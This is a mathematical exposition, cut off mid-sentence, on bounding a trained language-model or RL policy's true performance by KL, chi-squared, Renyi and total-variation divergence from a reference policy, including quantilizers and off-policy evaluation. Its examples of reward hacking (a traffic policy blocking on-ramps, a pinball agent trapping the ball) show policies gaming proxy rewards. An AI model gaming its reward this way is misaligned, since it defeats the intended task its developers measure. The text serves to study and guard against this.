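# Bounding a policy's true performance by its divergence from a trusted reference policy

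## The problem and the ways of measuring distance from a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, where the situation is the room's temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. A language model is also a policy, which responds to a prompt x with a whole response y with probability π(y|x). Developers usually improve the model by training it further to raise some score. This training moves it away from the original policy, but much of what they know about its behaviour comes from that original policy. Divergence-based bounds show how much of that knowledge still applies to the new policy, based on a measure of how far it has moved.

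A policy's true performance is its average true reward, J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)], where r is the score one cares about and E_π averages over prompts x and the policy's responses y. For most tasks, nobody can compute the true reward as often as training needs it, so developers train on a measurable substitute, called a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the proxy is the output of a reward model trained to predict their judgements. Other proxies are written by hand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is for short commuting times and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway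 fast while cars on the ramps stood still. Lambert calls it over-optimization when training on a proxy first improves the true objective and then harms it.

### What "trusted" means, and three questions about the trained policy

The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy from which one measures distance. For language models, according to Lambert, it is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. It can be trusted because someone has run it and measured its average true reward, so that J(π_ref) is known, or because annotators have labelled a sample of its outputs, which can then be used to evaluate other policies or train a reward model. Neither implies that every output is good. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use "trust" more narrowly, to mean only confidence that a policy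 will avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. They add that the reference in language-model training is usually a predictive model of trusted people, not the people themselves.

A known J(π_ref) also gives a natural threshold for reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, since the designer would have done better to keep the reference.

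People often conflate three questions about staying close to a reference policy that need different measures. One is how far J(π) can lie from J(π_ref). This question requires no dataset if J(π_ref) is known, and the answer depends on the two policies and the range of the reward.

Off-policy evaluation is the separate problem of estimating J(π) from rewards observed on the reference policy's outputs. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) treats it for robots and other control tasks. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets up the same problem for language-model agents, where the aim is to estimate J(π) without running π in the real environment. The quality of the estimate depends on the amount of data, and it can be good even when the performance gap is large, provided the reference produces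 the trained policy's outputs often enough. In plain text generation, by contrast, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that sampling responses from the new model is cheap but having experts grade them is expensive.

The next question is how wrong a reward model can be on the trained policy's outputs if it predicts the true reward accurately on the reference policy's outputs. The model is fitted to annotators' labels, but it returns a score for any response, including responses unlike any the annotators saw. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), stresses that accurate prediction on the reference policy's outputs does not guarantee accurate prediction on the new policy's outputs, and that the optimizer picks the new policy for its high predicted reward. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under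 Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split the total error into parts. Using more prompts and responses shrinks the part that comes from their finite number, but not the part that comes from the shift between the two policies.

### The measures

All the usual measures summarise one quantity, the importance weight w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), which is how many times likelier the trained policy makes an output than the reference does. (The formulas here leave out the prompt.) Under the reference policy the weight averages exactly 1. The measures differ in how they treat its departures from 1:

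- Total variation is TV = ½ Σ |π(y) − π_ref(y)|, or half the average of |w − 1| under the reference. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses.
- KL divergence is KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log w], the average log weight under the trained policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.
- Chi-squared divergence is χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²], the variance of the weight under the reference policy. It also equals E_π[w] − 1.
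- Rényi divergence of order α is D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E_ref[w^α] / (α − 1), a family that runs from mild to severe as α grows.

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, collect the properties of the Rényi family. As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and at α = ∞ it is the logarithm of the largest weight. It never decreases as α rises, which gives the ordering

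KL ≤ D_2 = log(1 + χ²) ≤ D_∞.

The ordering KL ≤ D_2 ≤ D_∞ follows from writing all three in terms of w over the trained policy's outputs. KL is the average of log w. D_2 is the log of the average of w, which is at least as large as KL because the logarithm is concave. D_∞ is the log of the maximum of w, which is at least as large as D_2 because an average cannot exceed a maximum. A small χ² guarantees a small KL, but χ² can be arbitrarily large or infinite even when KL is small.

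Developers of language models watch KL more than the other measures. The standard fine-tuning objective subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, and estimating it takes little computation. Developers sample responses from the trained model, compute each response's log-probability under the trained and reference models, and average the differences. χ² is harder to estimate this way because a few enormous weights can dominate the average.

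In tasks that run over many steps, a policy's actions also affect which states it reaches later. The same formulas can account for this if π and π_ref are replaced with the policies' occupancy measures, which are the long-run distributions of states and actions they visit. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two comparisons give the same result for chat models in the usual setting of one prompt and one response.

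### A rare response made common

Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 10⁻⁹. Training raises this to 1% and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The importance weight is then ten million for the rare response and about 0.99 for the others.

A second policy might sample from the reference and return only responses that pass a strict filter, which 1% of them do. Each response it can return is then 100 times as likely as under the reference, so its weight is 100 on all of them. van Erven and Harremoës show that when one distribution is another restricted to some set, the Rényi divergence of the first from the second is minus the log of the set's probability at every order, which is log 100 for this policy.

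| Measure | Rare response raised to 1% | Only the filtered 1% kept | What the number bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.99 | Performance gap, when the reward has a known range |
| KL | 0.15 nats | 4.6 nats | Performance gap, more loosely |
| χ² | about 100,000 | 99 | Estimation from reference data; transfer of a reward model |
| D_2 | 11.5 | 4.6 | The same as χ², on a log scale |
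| D_∞ | 16.1 | 4.6 | Worst case: how much likelier any outcome can become |

The filtered policy is thirty times farther from the reference than the policy with the rare response by KL, but about a thousand times nearer by χ². The rare response contributes 1% of log(10,000,000), or 0.16 nats, to the KL, and the slightly lower probability of every other response subtracts 0.01. The rare response also contributes 1% of ten million, or 100,000, to the average weight, which determines χ². Laidlaw and colleagues describe the KL penalty on an output as growing linearly with the log weight and the χ² penalty as growing exponentially.

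Which ranking is right depends on the question. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total variation caps the performance gap, so the policy with the rare response performs within 0.01 of the reference, while the filtered policy could differ from it by as much as 0.99. KL also gives a cap, through an inequality covered with the theorems on performance, but in the rare-response case that cap is about 0.27, although the gap can be at most 0.01. These caps depend on the range of the reward. If the rare response has a reward of −1,000 while ordinary responses still score between 0 and 1, performance falls by about 10. D_∞ is the relevant measure for harms like that. In this example it allows the expected loss to grow by a factor of up to ten million, and the loss grows by that full factor, from one millionth under the reference to about 10.

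The ranking of the two policies reverses for estimation. The standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight. Metelli and colleagues use the effective sample size, N/(1 + χ²), to estimate roughly how many samples from the trained policy N logged samples are equivalent to. A million logged responses are equivalent to 10,000 samples from the filtered policy and 10 from the policy with the rare response. The failure would also be hard to detect, because in about 999 out of 1,000 such datasets the rare response never occurs, every weight is 0.99, and the effective sample size computed from those weights is the full million. In the remaining dataset the rare response occurs once, and if its reward is 1, it adds 10 to the estimate of a quantity that cannot exceed 1. *Causal Judge Evaluation* warns that a high effective sample size does not show that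 the logged data cover the regions where the new policy concentrates.

How well a reward model's accuracy transfers to another policy also depends on χ². Tang and colleagues prove that the gap between proxy and true performance under the trained policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. In the rare-response example that factor is 316, and a reward model can reach the bound. A model that is exactly right on every response except the rare one, to which it gives 1 where the true reward is 0, has a root-mean-square error of about 0.00003 under the reference, far too small for any test set to reveal. Under the trained policy its average error is 0.01, which is 316 times as much. With a more ordinary root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is 32, which is vacuous because the reward scale ends at 1. In *Correcting the Mythos of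 KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue for χ² because its value, unlike that of KL, tracks how well accuracy transfers.

The policy with the rare response is an extreme case and does not show that training commonly produces such policies. But it does show that reporting a KL of 0.15 nats from the reference leaves the estimation and transfer questions open. The 0.15 is also hard to estimate from samples. A batch of 100 responses from the trained policy has a 37% chance of not including the rare response, in which case the estimated KL is slightly below zero.

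### Direction, factors of two and the word "coverage"

KL is not symmetric, and some papers use the other order. KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the trained policy favours outputs that are very unlikely under the reference, and infinite when it produces something the reference never would. KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the trained policy stops producing outputs that were common under the reference. In the rare-response example, KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.01 nats, so a developer monitoring it would see almost no sign of the change. KL penalties normally use KL(π‖π_ref), which Lambert calls the reverse KL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers, minimises a KL in the opposite order, with the distribution of the answers first and the model second.

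KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". Two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and an imitator of that person takes it with a tiny probability. The person's divergence from the imitator is then tiny. A trained policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. A policy can therefore be close to a model of trusted behaviour without being close to the behaviour itself. They still prefer KL to total variation as a constraint, because a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference never takes an action that the reference never takes, while a policy within a total variation limit might.

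Papers also differ in the constants they use. Huang, Zhan and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of χ², which would turn the 100,000 above into 50,000, while Laidlaw and colleagues leave it out. Van Erven and Harremoës define total variation without the ½, so it ranges from 0 to 2. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) divides the Rényi divergence by α, which would halve D_2 to 5.8.

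"Coverage" needs the most care because papers use it for different quantities. The coverage coefficient of Huang, Zhan and colleagues is the average importance weight under a policy, E_π[w], which equals 1 + χ² when χ² is defined without a factor of ½. This is the meaning that fits the measures above, and its value in the example is 100,000. Tang and colleagues use the name for the square root of this quantity, which is 316 in the example. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines "response coverage" as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that a policy gives an optimal response. This is the average number of attempts a model needs to produce an optimal response. It depends on a single policy and a reward, so it does not measure the distance between two policies.

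## Theorems on how far performance can fall

If the reference policy's true performance J(π_ref) has been measured, an upper bound on the fall, J(π_ref) − J(π), gives a lower bound on the trained policy's true performance J(π) without any new measurement of the true reward. Each bound combines a divergence with an assumption about the true reward, and weaker assumptions require a stricter divergence.

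| Assumption about the true reward | Bound | Where the bound becomes vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and R | Fall ≤ R·TV | TV = 1 |
| Between 0 and R | Fall ≤ R√(KL/2) (Pinsker) | KL = 2 nats |
| Between 0 and R | Fall ≤ R√(1 − e^(−KL)) (Bretagnolle–Huber) | Never, but it exceeds 0.99R from 3.9 nats |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale σ | Fall ≤ σ√(2KL) | No fixed point, since the reward has no floor |
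| Finite variance under the reference | Fall ≤ √(χ²·Var_ref(r)) | No fixed point, unless the reward has a floor |
| A loss ℓ ≥ 0 with a finite moment of order α/(α−1) | E_π[ℓ] ≤ (e^(D_α)·E_ref[ℓ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α) | Where the right side reaches the largest possible loss |

The thresholds in the first three rows are for a perfect reference, with J(π_ref) = R. If rewards cannot be negative, performance cannot fall by more than J(π_ref), so these bounds become vacuous at smaller divergences when the reference is imperfect. For example, if J(π_ref) = R/2, Pinsker's bound becomes vacuous once the KL divergence reaches half a nat.

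### Rewards with a known range

Training moves probability from some responses to others, and the total amount moved is the total variation distance (TV). If rewards lie between 0 and R, performance falls furthest when every response that lost probability has reward R and every response that gained it has reward 0. The fall is then R·TV.

To get from KL to a fall in performance, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, turn the reward into a coin toss. After each response, toss a coin that lands heads with probability r/R. The overall chance of heads is p = J(π)/R under the trained policy and q = J(π_ref)/R under the reference. Processing an output, even randomly, never increases the KL divergence between two distributions, so

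kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref).

Pinsker's inequality follows by calculus. As a function of p, kl(p, q) and its slope are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is at least 4. Hence kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², and performance falls by at most R√(KL/2).

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds TV using the overlap B = Σ √(π(y)·π_ref(y)). Writing B as the average of e^(−½ log w) under the trained policy shows that B² ≥ e^(−KL), because the exponential function is convex. Cauchy–Schwarz gives B² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV), since the smaller of the two probabilities sums to 1 − TV over all responses and the larger to 1 + TV. Combining the two gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). Pinsker's bound is tighter when KL is below 1.59 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that, which is why *On f-Divergences* (2018) treats them as counterparts. Some papers use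 the simpler but weaker form TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−KL), which is tighter than Pinsker's bound above 1.63 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends either form over Pinsker from 2 nats upwards.

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1, but at 10 nats it still allows performance to fall by 99.998% of its range. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF with delayed rewards, combined Pinsker's bound with the weaker form of Bretagnolle–Huber and tested the combined bound in simulations at three levels of KL. The simulations never violated it, but at small KL the bound was about ten times too large.

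When J(π_ref) is known, solving kl(p, q) = KL directly for p removes part of this looseness. If the reference succeeds 99% of the time and the trained policy is 1 nat away, Pinsker's inequality guarantees a success rate of only 28%, while the exact solution guarantees 64%. The exact lower bound reaches zero at log 100, or 4.6 nats. No bound based on KL alone can be higher at that distance, because a policy that samples from the reference and keeps only the failures is 4.6 nats away and never succeeds.

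With many prompts, the KL in all these formulas is the average over prompts, so the bounds apply to average performance, not to performance on each prompt. An average of 1 nat could mean 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

### Rewards without a known range

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, objects that a bounded reward is unrealistic for most reward models, whose last layer can output any number. He assumes instead that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that for some σ and every λ,

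log E_ref[e^(λ(r − J(π_ref)))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality.

The bound comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that for any function f of the response,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f].

To see why, let π_f be the reference policy reweighted in proportion to e^f. Expanding the definition gives KL(π‖π_f) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[e^f], and a KL divergence cannot be negative. Now set f = −t(r − J(π_ref)) for some t > 0. The sub-Gaussian assumption turns the inequality into

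J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice, t = √(2KL)/σ, gives σ√(2KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the same steps to cap the gain from training. Pinsker's bound is a special case, because any reward between 0 and R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2.

If the reward is Gaussian under the reference policy, a policy can lose the full σ√(2KL) by reweighting the reference in proportion to e^(−tr). At 10 nats, the trained policy's average reward could fall by 4.5σ, to a level that the reference produces only about once in 250,000 responses.

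The same expression limits gains, and measured curves of reward against √KL have this shape. Mroueh concludes that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the limit and that only a reference policy with fatter reward tails can raise it. Fatter tails also let performance fall further. For a sub-gamma reward, whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential, he proves that performance can change by at most σ√(2KL) + c·KL, where c measures the weight of the tails. With c = σ, the bound at 10 nats is 14.5σ. If the lower tail is heavier than exponential, log E_ref[e^f] is infinite for every t, so KL gives no lower bound on performance. The constructed counterexamples use rewards with such tails.

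Mroueh also extends the upper bound to a policy that maximises a proxy with a KL penalty. The gain in true reward is at most the gain in proxy reward minus a term for the proxy's overestimation. If the overestimation grows at least in proportion to the divergence, the bound rises and then falls, as in overoptimization. The theorem assumes this growth, so it does not show where the decline begins. Because it gives only an upper bound, it also does not limit how far performance can fall.

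Another of his theorems bounds the gain that an evaluator would measure from m sampled responses per policy. Because the theorem assumes nothing about how rewards vary under the trained policy, the bound contains an extra term proportional to D_α − KL, where the strength of the KL penalty sets the order α > 1. This term does not shrink as m grows, and it is largest for policies with a modest KL and a few very large importance weights.

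### Using the trained policy's own tails

All the bounds so far describe rewards under the reference policy. Mroueh's "tail-adaptive" theorem also uses their spread under the trained policy. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ_ref under the reference and σ_π under the trained policy, then for every order α between 0 and 1,

|J(π) − J(π_ref)| ≤ √(2((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²)·D_α/α).

One way to derive the formula uses an intermediate policy proportional to π^α·π_ref^(1−α). The sub-Gaussian bound applies to the step from π to this policy and to the step from π_ref to it. The two KL divergences, weighted by α and 1 − α, add up to (1 − α)D_α, and Cauchy–Schwarz combines the steps. As α approaches 1, the formula returns to σ_ref√(2KL(π‖π_ref)). As α approaches 0, it becomes σ_π√(2KL(π_ref‖π)), with the KL reversed.

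The reversed bound can be substantially tighter when training makes rewards more uniform. Suppose the reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under the reference, and training lowers its mean by 1 and its standard deviation to 0.1, with no other difference between the policies. The usual bound on the fall is 2.15, while the reversed bound is 1.39, even though KL(π_ref‖π) is 97 nats.

The theorem is awkward to use as a safety guarantee because it requires σ_π, which describes how the true reward varies under the trained policy, and nobody has yet evaluated that policy. A developer who could establish σ_π by sampling true rewards could estimate J(π) from the same sample. The theorem is more useful for explaining why gains fall short of the √KL ceiling. Mroueh also uses it to argue that replacing the KL constraint with a D_α constraint of order below 1 may lower the achievable reward, and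 cites experiments with related divergences that found such a drop.

### Finite variance and higher moments

A bound based on χ² needs only a finite variance under the reference. Because the importance weight averages 1 under the reference, subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the following expression:

J(π_ref) − J(π) = E_ref[(1 − w)(r − J(π_ref))].

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right side is at most √(E_ref[(1 − w)²])·√(Var_ref(r)), which equals √(χ²·Var_ref(r)). Equality holds whenever the change in each response's weight, w − 1, is a linear function of its reward, so no tighter bound follows from χ² and the variance alone. For example, if the reference succeeds 99% of the time and the trained policy keeps only the failures, χ² is 99 and the variance of success is 0.0099. The bound is then 0.99, which matches the actual drop in performance from 0.99 to 0.

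The variance is practical because one can estimate it from labelled reference outputs, but the estimate misses rare extremes. If the rare response from the earlier example scores −1,000 and all the others score the same as each other, that response accounts for all the variance, and no realistic sample would contain it.

Hölder's inequality generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to other moments. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, apply it to a classifier that was accurate on one distribution of inputs and now faces another. The mathematics is the same for policies. For a loss ℓ that is never negative, such as the shortfall from a perfect score, and for any α > 1,

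E_π[ℓ] = E_ref[wℓ] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α)·(E_ref[ℓ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

The first factor equals e^((α−1)D_α/α), which gives the form in the table. A larger α requires a stricter limit on the policy's divergence but a weaker condition on the loss. The loss needs a finite third moment at α = 1.5, a finite second moment at α = 2, and only a finite mean at α = ∞, where the expected loss is at most e^(D_∞) times its value under the reference policy.

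If the loss also has a maximum M, Mansour and colleagues simplify the bound to (e^(D_α)·E_ref[ℓ])^((α−1)/α)·M^(1/α). Once e^(D_α)·E_ref[ℓ] reaches M, the bound is no lower than M and so adds no information. If the reference's average loss is 1% of M, the bound is therefore informative only when the divergence is below about 4.6 nats, whatever the order α. Below that limit, a higher order gives a tighter bound for the same number of nats.

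### The probability of a rare disaster

Average performance may matter less than the probability of some set A of disastrous responses. Suppose the reference policy produces a response in A with probability π_ref(A) = 10⁻⁶, and the trained policy is within 10 nats of the reference.

For KL, let the coin land heads whenever the response is in A. Then kl(π(A), π_ref(A)) ≤ KL. The entropy of a coin toss is at most log 2, so kl(p, q) ≥ p log(1/q) − log 2, and therefore

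π(A) ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/π_ref(A)).

With these numbers the bound is 10.69/13.82, or 77%. The exact maximum, found by solving the kl equation numerically, is 76%. A policy reaches it by multiplying the probability of every disastrous response by about 763,000 and scaling down the probabilities of all other responses.

For the Rényi divergences, apply Hölder's inequality to a loss of 1 on A and 0 elsewhere:

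π(A) ≤ (π_ref(A)·e^(D_α))^((α−1)/α).

At 10 nats, e^(D_α) is about 22,000. The bound is √0.022, or 15%, for D_2 and 2.2% for D_∞. These bounds are also close to exact. For any reference and any sufficiently large budget, Mansour and colleagues construct a distribution that almost reaches the bound.

| Budget | KL | D_2 | D_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 12% | 0.16% | 0.0003% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
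| 10 nats | 77% | 15% | 2.2% |

A developer who has measured only KL cannot use the columns to the right, because D_2 and D_∞ may be larger than KL. For example, the policy that raises the probability of disaster to 76% has a KL of 10 nats, but a D_2 of 13.3 and a D_∞ of 13.5.

The KL formula cannot give a bound below 5%, because its log 2 term alone contributes that much. For small KL budgets, a developer has to solve for the bound numerically instead. To keep the probability of the disaster below 1%, the developer would have to limit KL to 0.08 nats, D_2 to 4.6 nats or D_∞ to 9.2 nats.

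Making the event A rarer tightens the KL bound much less than the Rényi bounds. If π_ref(A) is 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, the KL bound at 10 nats only halves, to 39%, while the D_2 bound shrinks a thousandfold and the D_∞ bound a millionfold. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) chose the Rényi family for a similar problem in applied probability, bounding how much a small change in a model's parameters alters the probability of a rare event. Their bounds keep the right scale as the event becomes rarer.

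However, a limit on D_∞ is hard to satisfy. Metelli and colleagues note that for robots whose actions carry Gaussian noise, D_∞ is infinite whenever the new policy's noise is wider than the old one's. They therefore require only that D_2 be finite.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed a policy around the D_∞ bound in *Quantilizers* (2016). A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of them, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% of what the reference does. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the reference, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference could take.

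No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so D_∞ is at most log(1/q). For any cost c ≥ 0, it follows that

E_π[c] = E_ref[w·c] ≤ E_ref[c]/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's article, gives two examples. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The designer only needs to know that the average cost under the reference is small, not what the cost is. The expected cost reaches the upper limit when all the costly actions score well on the proxy. If cost and proxy reward are unrelated, the expected cost does not rise above the reference's.

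Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee earns more proxy reward. A guarantee that holds for every possible cost must hold when only one action has a cost, so the policy can give each action at most 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer maximises the proxy under that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions the most probability allowed until the total reaches 1. D_∞ is therefore the divergence to limit when the designer knows only the cost's average under the reference.

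Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap. It returns one of n draws from the reference, so no response becomes more than n times as likely and expected cost rises at most n-fold. Mroueh proves, under a mild condition on the reward, that best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n and its χ² divergence at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 100 these bounds are 3.6 nats and 49, compared with 4.6 nats and 99 for a 0.01-quantilizer, which has the same 100-fold cap. His results also imply that if the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response, true performance falls by at most 2ε·TV, because best-of-n never lowers the average proxy reward. This condition is strict because the proxy must be accurate even on responses that the reference almost never gives.

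The quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs being nonnegative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward and shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on that hidden reward. Suppose the reference takes two actions equally often, with hidden rewards of +100 and −100, so that it looks harmless because its average is zero. If the proxy ranks the bad action higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes it and gets a hidden reward of −100. Carey also proves that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, every policy except exact imitation of the reference can do arbitrarily badly.

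Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the reference. In one task, a pinball game, the hidden reward penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation in only one task, a hopping robot, and somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, which was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

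MIRI lists further weaknesses of quantilizers. Their guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution. They do poorly in repeated games, where a factor of 1/q can apply at every move, and in settings where the reference's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

More fundamentally, a capped policy can do only what the reference sometimes does. To reliably solve a problem that the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of 1/10,000 or less. If the reference causes a disaster once in a million attempts, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of causing it is then at least 1%. If the reference also solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the bound rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The cap therefore protects against disasters only when the reference finds good solutions much more often than it causes disasters.

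## Theorems on estimating performance from the reference policy's data

The bounds on the fall in performance need only one measurement, J(π_ref). A developer who has kept the reference policy's outputs and their true rewards can also estimate the trained policy's performance, J(π), without running it. The number of outputs needed depends on the divergence between the two policies, and two well-known results seem to conflict on which divergence determines it. Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

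### The importance-sampling estimator

Suppose the reference policy produced n responses y_1, …, y_n, each with a known reward. The importance-sampling estimate of the trained policy's performance is

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ w(y_i)·r(y_i).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible datasets is the right answer, because the reference probabilities cancel:

E_ref[w·r] = Σ π_ref(y)·(π(y)/π_ref(y))·r(y) = Σ π(y)·r(y) = J(π).

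The cancellation fails for responses that only the trained policy can produce, because they never appear in the data. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that the estimate is then too low on average if rewards cannot be negative. An error in this direction does not invalidate a lower bound.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any particular dataset. Its variance is

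Var(Ĵ) = (E_ref[w²r²] − J(π)²)/n ≤ E_ref[w²]/n = (1 + χ²)/n.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, points out that the estimate's variance is exactly χ²/n if every response earns a reward of 1. The true performance is then 1 for any policy, but the estimate is the average weight in the sample, which varies from sample to sample.

The effective sample size comes from comparing this variance with that of an ordinary average. If a developer could sample m responses from the trained policy and average their rewards, the variance would be at most 1/m. The two bounds are equal when m = n/(1 + χ²), which is the effective sample size. Since χ² is usually unknown, practitioners instead compute (Σw)²/Σw² from the weights in the sample.

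### Bounds that hold with high probability

Metelli and colleagues turn the variance into a guarantee with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity with variance v exceeds its mean by λ or more to 1/(1 + λ²/v). Setting that limit equal to δ and solving for λ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ Ĵ − √((1 − δ)(1 + χ²)/(δn)).

With a million logged responses and 95% confidence, the subtracted margin is 0.044 for the policy that keeps only the filtered 1% of the reference's responses, where 1 + χ² is 100. For the policy that raises one rare response to 1%, 1 + χ² is about 100,000 and the margin is 1.4, which makes the bound vacuous.

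Cantelli's inequality uses nothing but the variance, so high confidence is expensive. At 99.99%, the margin for the filtered policy grows to 1.0. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, get a much better dependence on δ when no weight exceeds a known maximum M. Their margin, from Bernstein's inequality, is

2M·log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2(1 + χ²)·log(1/δ)/n).

For the filtered policy, this bound is 0.025 at 95% confidence and only 0.044 at 99.99%. For the policy with the rare response, M is ten million and the first term alone is 20. The dependence on χ² is provably unavoidable in the worst case. If the reward can be 1 everywhere and n exceeds M²/χ², the error is at least √(χ²/(4n)) with some fixed positive probability.

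The weights are often unbounded. Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case when χ² is finite. It holds simultaneously for every predictor in a class, and its margin shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8), slightly more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2).

Thomas and colleagues address the case where the weighted return has a finite maximum that is far larger than its typical values. They tested several bounds on mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each trajectory (one run of states, actions and rewards) lasted up to 20 steps, and its weight was the product of one ratio per step. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 trajectories was 316, and the average was 0.191.

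| Inequality | How the size of the weights enters | 95% lower bound on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return, over √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible weighted return, over n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest weighted return in the sample | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | A cap chosen from part of the data | 0.154 |

The method caps every weighted return at some value c. Capping can't raise the mean, so any lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. A small c can push the capped mean far below the true one, while a large c brings back the problem of the huge maximum. The method uses 5% of the data to choose c, which was around 100 here, and the other 95% to compute the bound, because the theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the data it is applied to.

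These bounds still require large amounts of data. In a simulator of advertising on a large company's website, a new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per trajectory against 0.0765 for the old one. Thomas and colleagues needed two million trajectories from the old policy to conclude with 95% confidence that the new one was better. The lower bound on the new policy's performance was then 0.077, and it rose to 0.0803 with five million trajectories. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that needing this much data rules the method out where data are scarce, as in robotics.

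### Why exp(KL) and χ² give different sample sizes

All these margins depend on χ² or on the largest weight. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) instead show that about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient. Since KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), e^KL is never larger than 1 + χ² and can be far smaller.

Their theorem has two halves. Write KL for KL(π‖π_ref) and ‖r‖ for √(E_π[r²]), which is at most 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. If n = e^(KL+t) for some t ≥ 0, then the average absolute error satisfies

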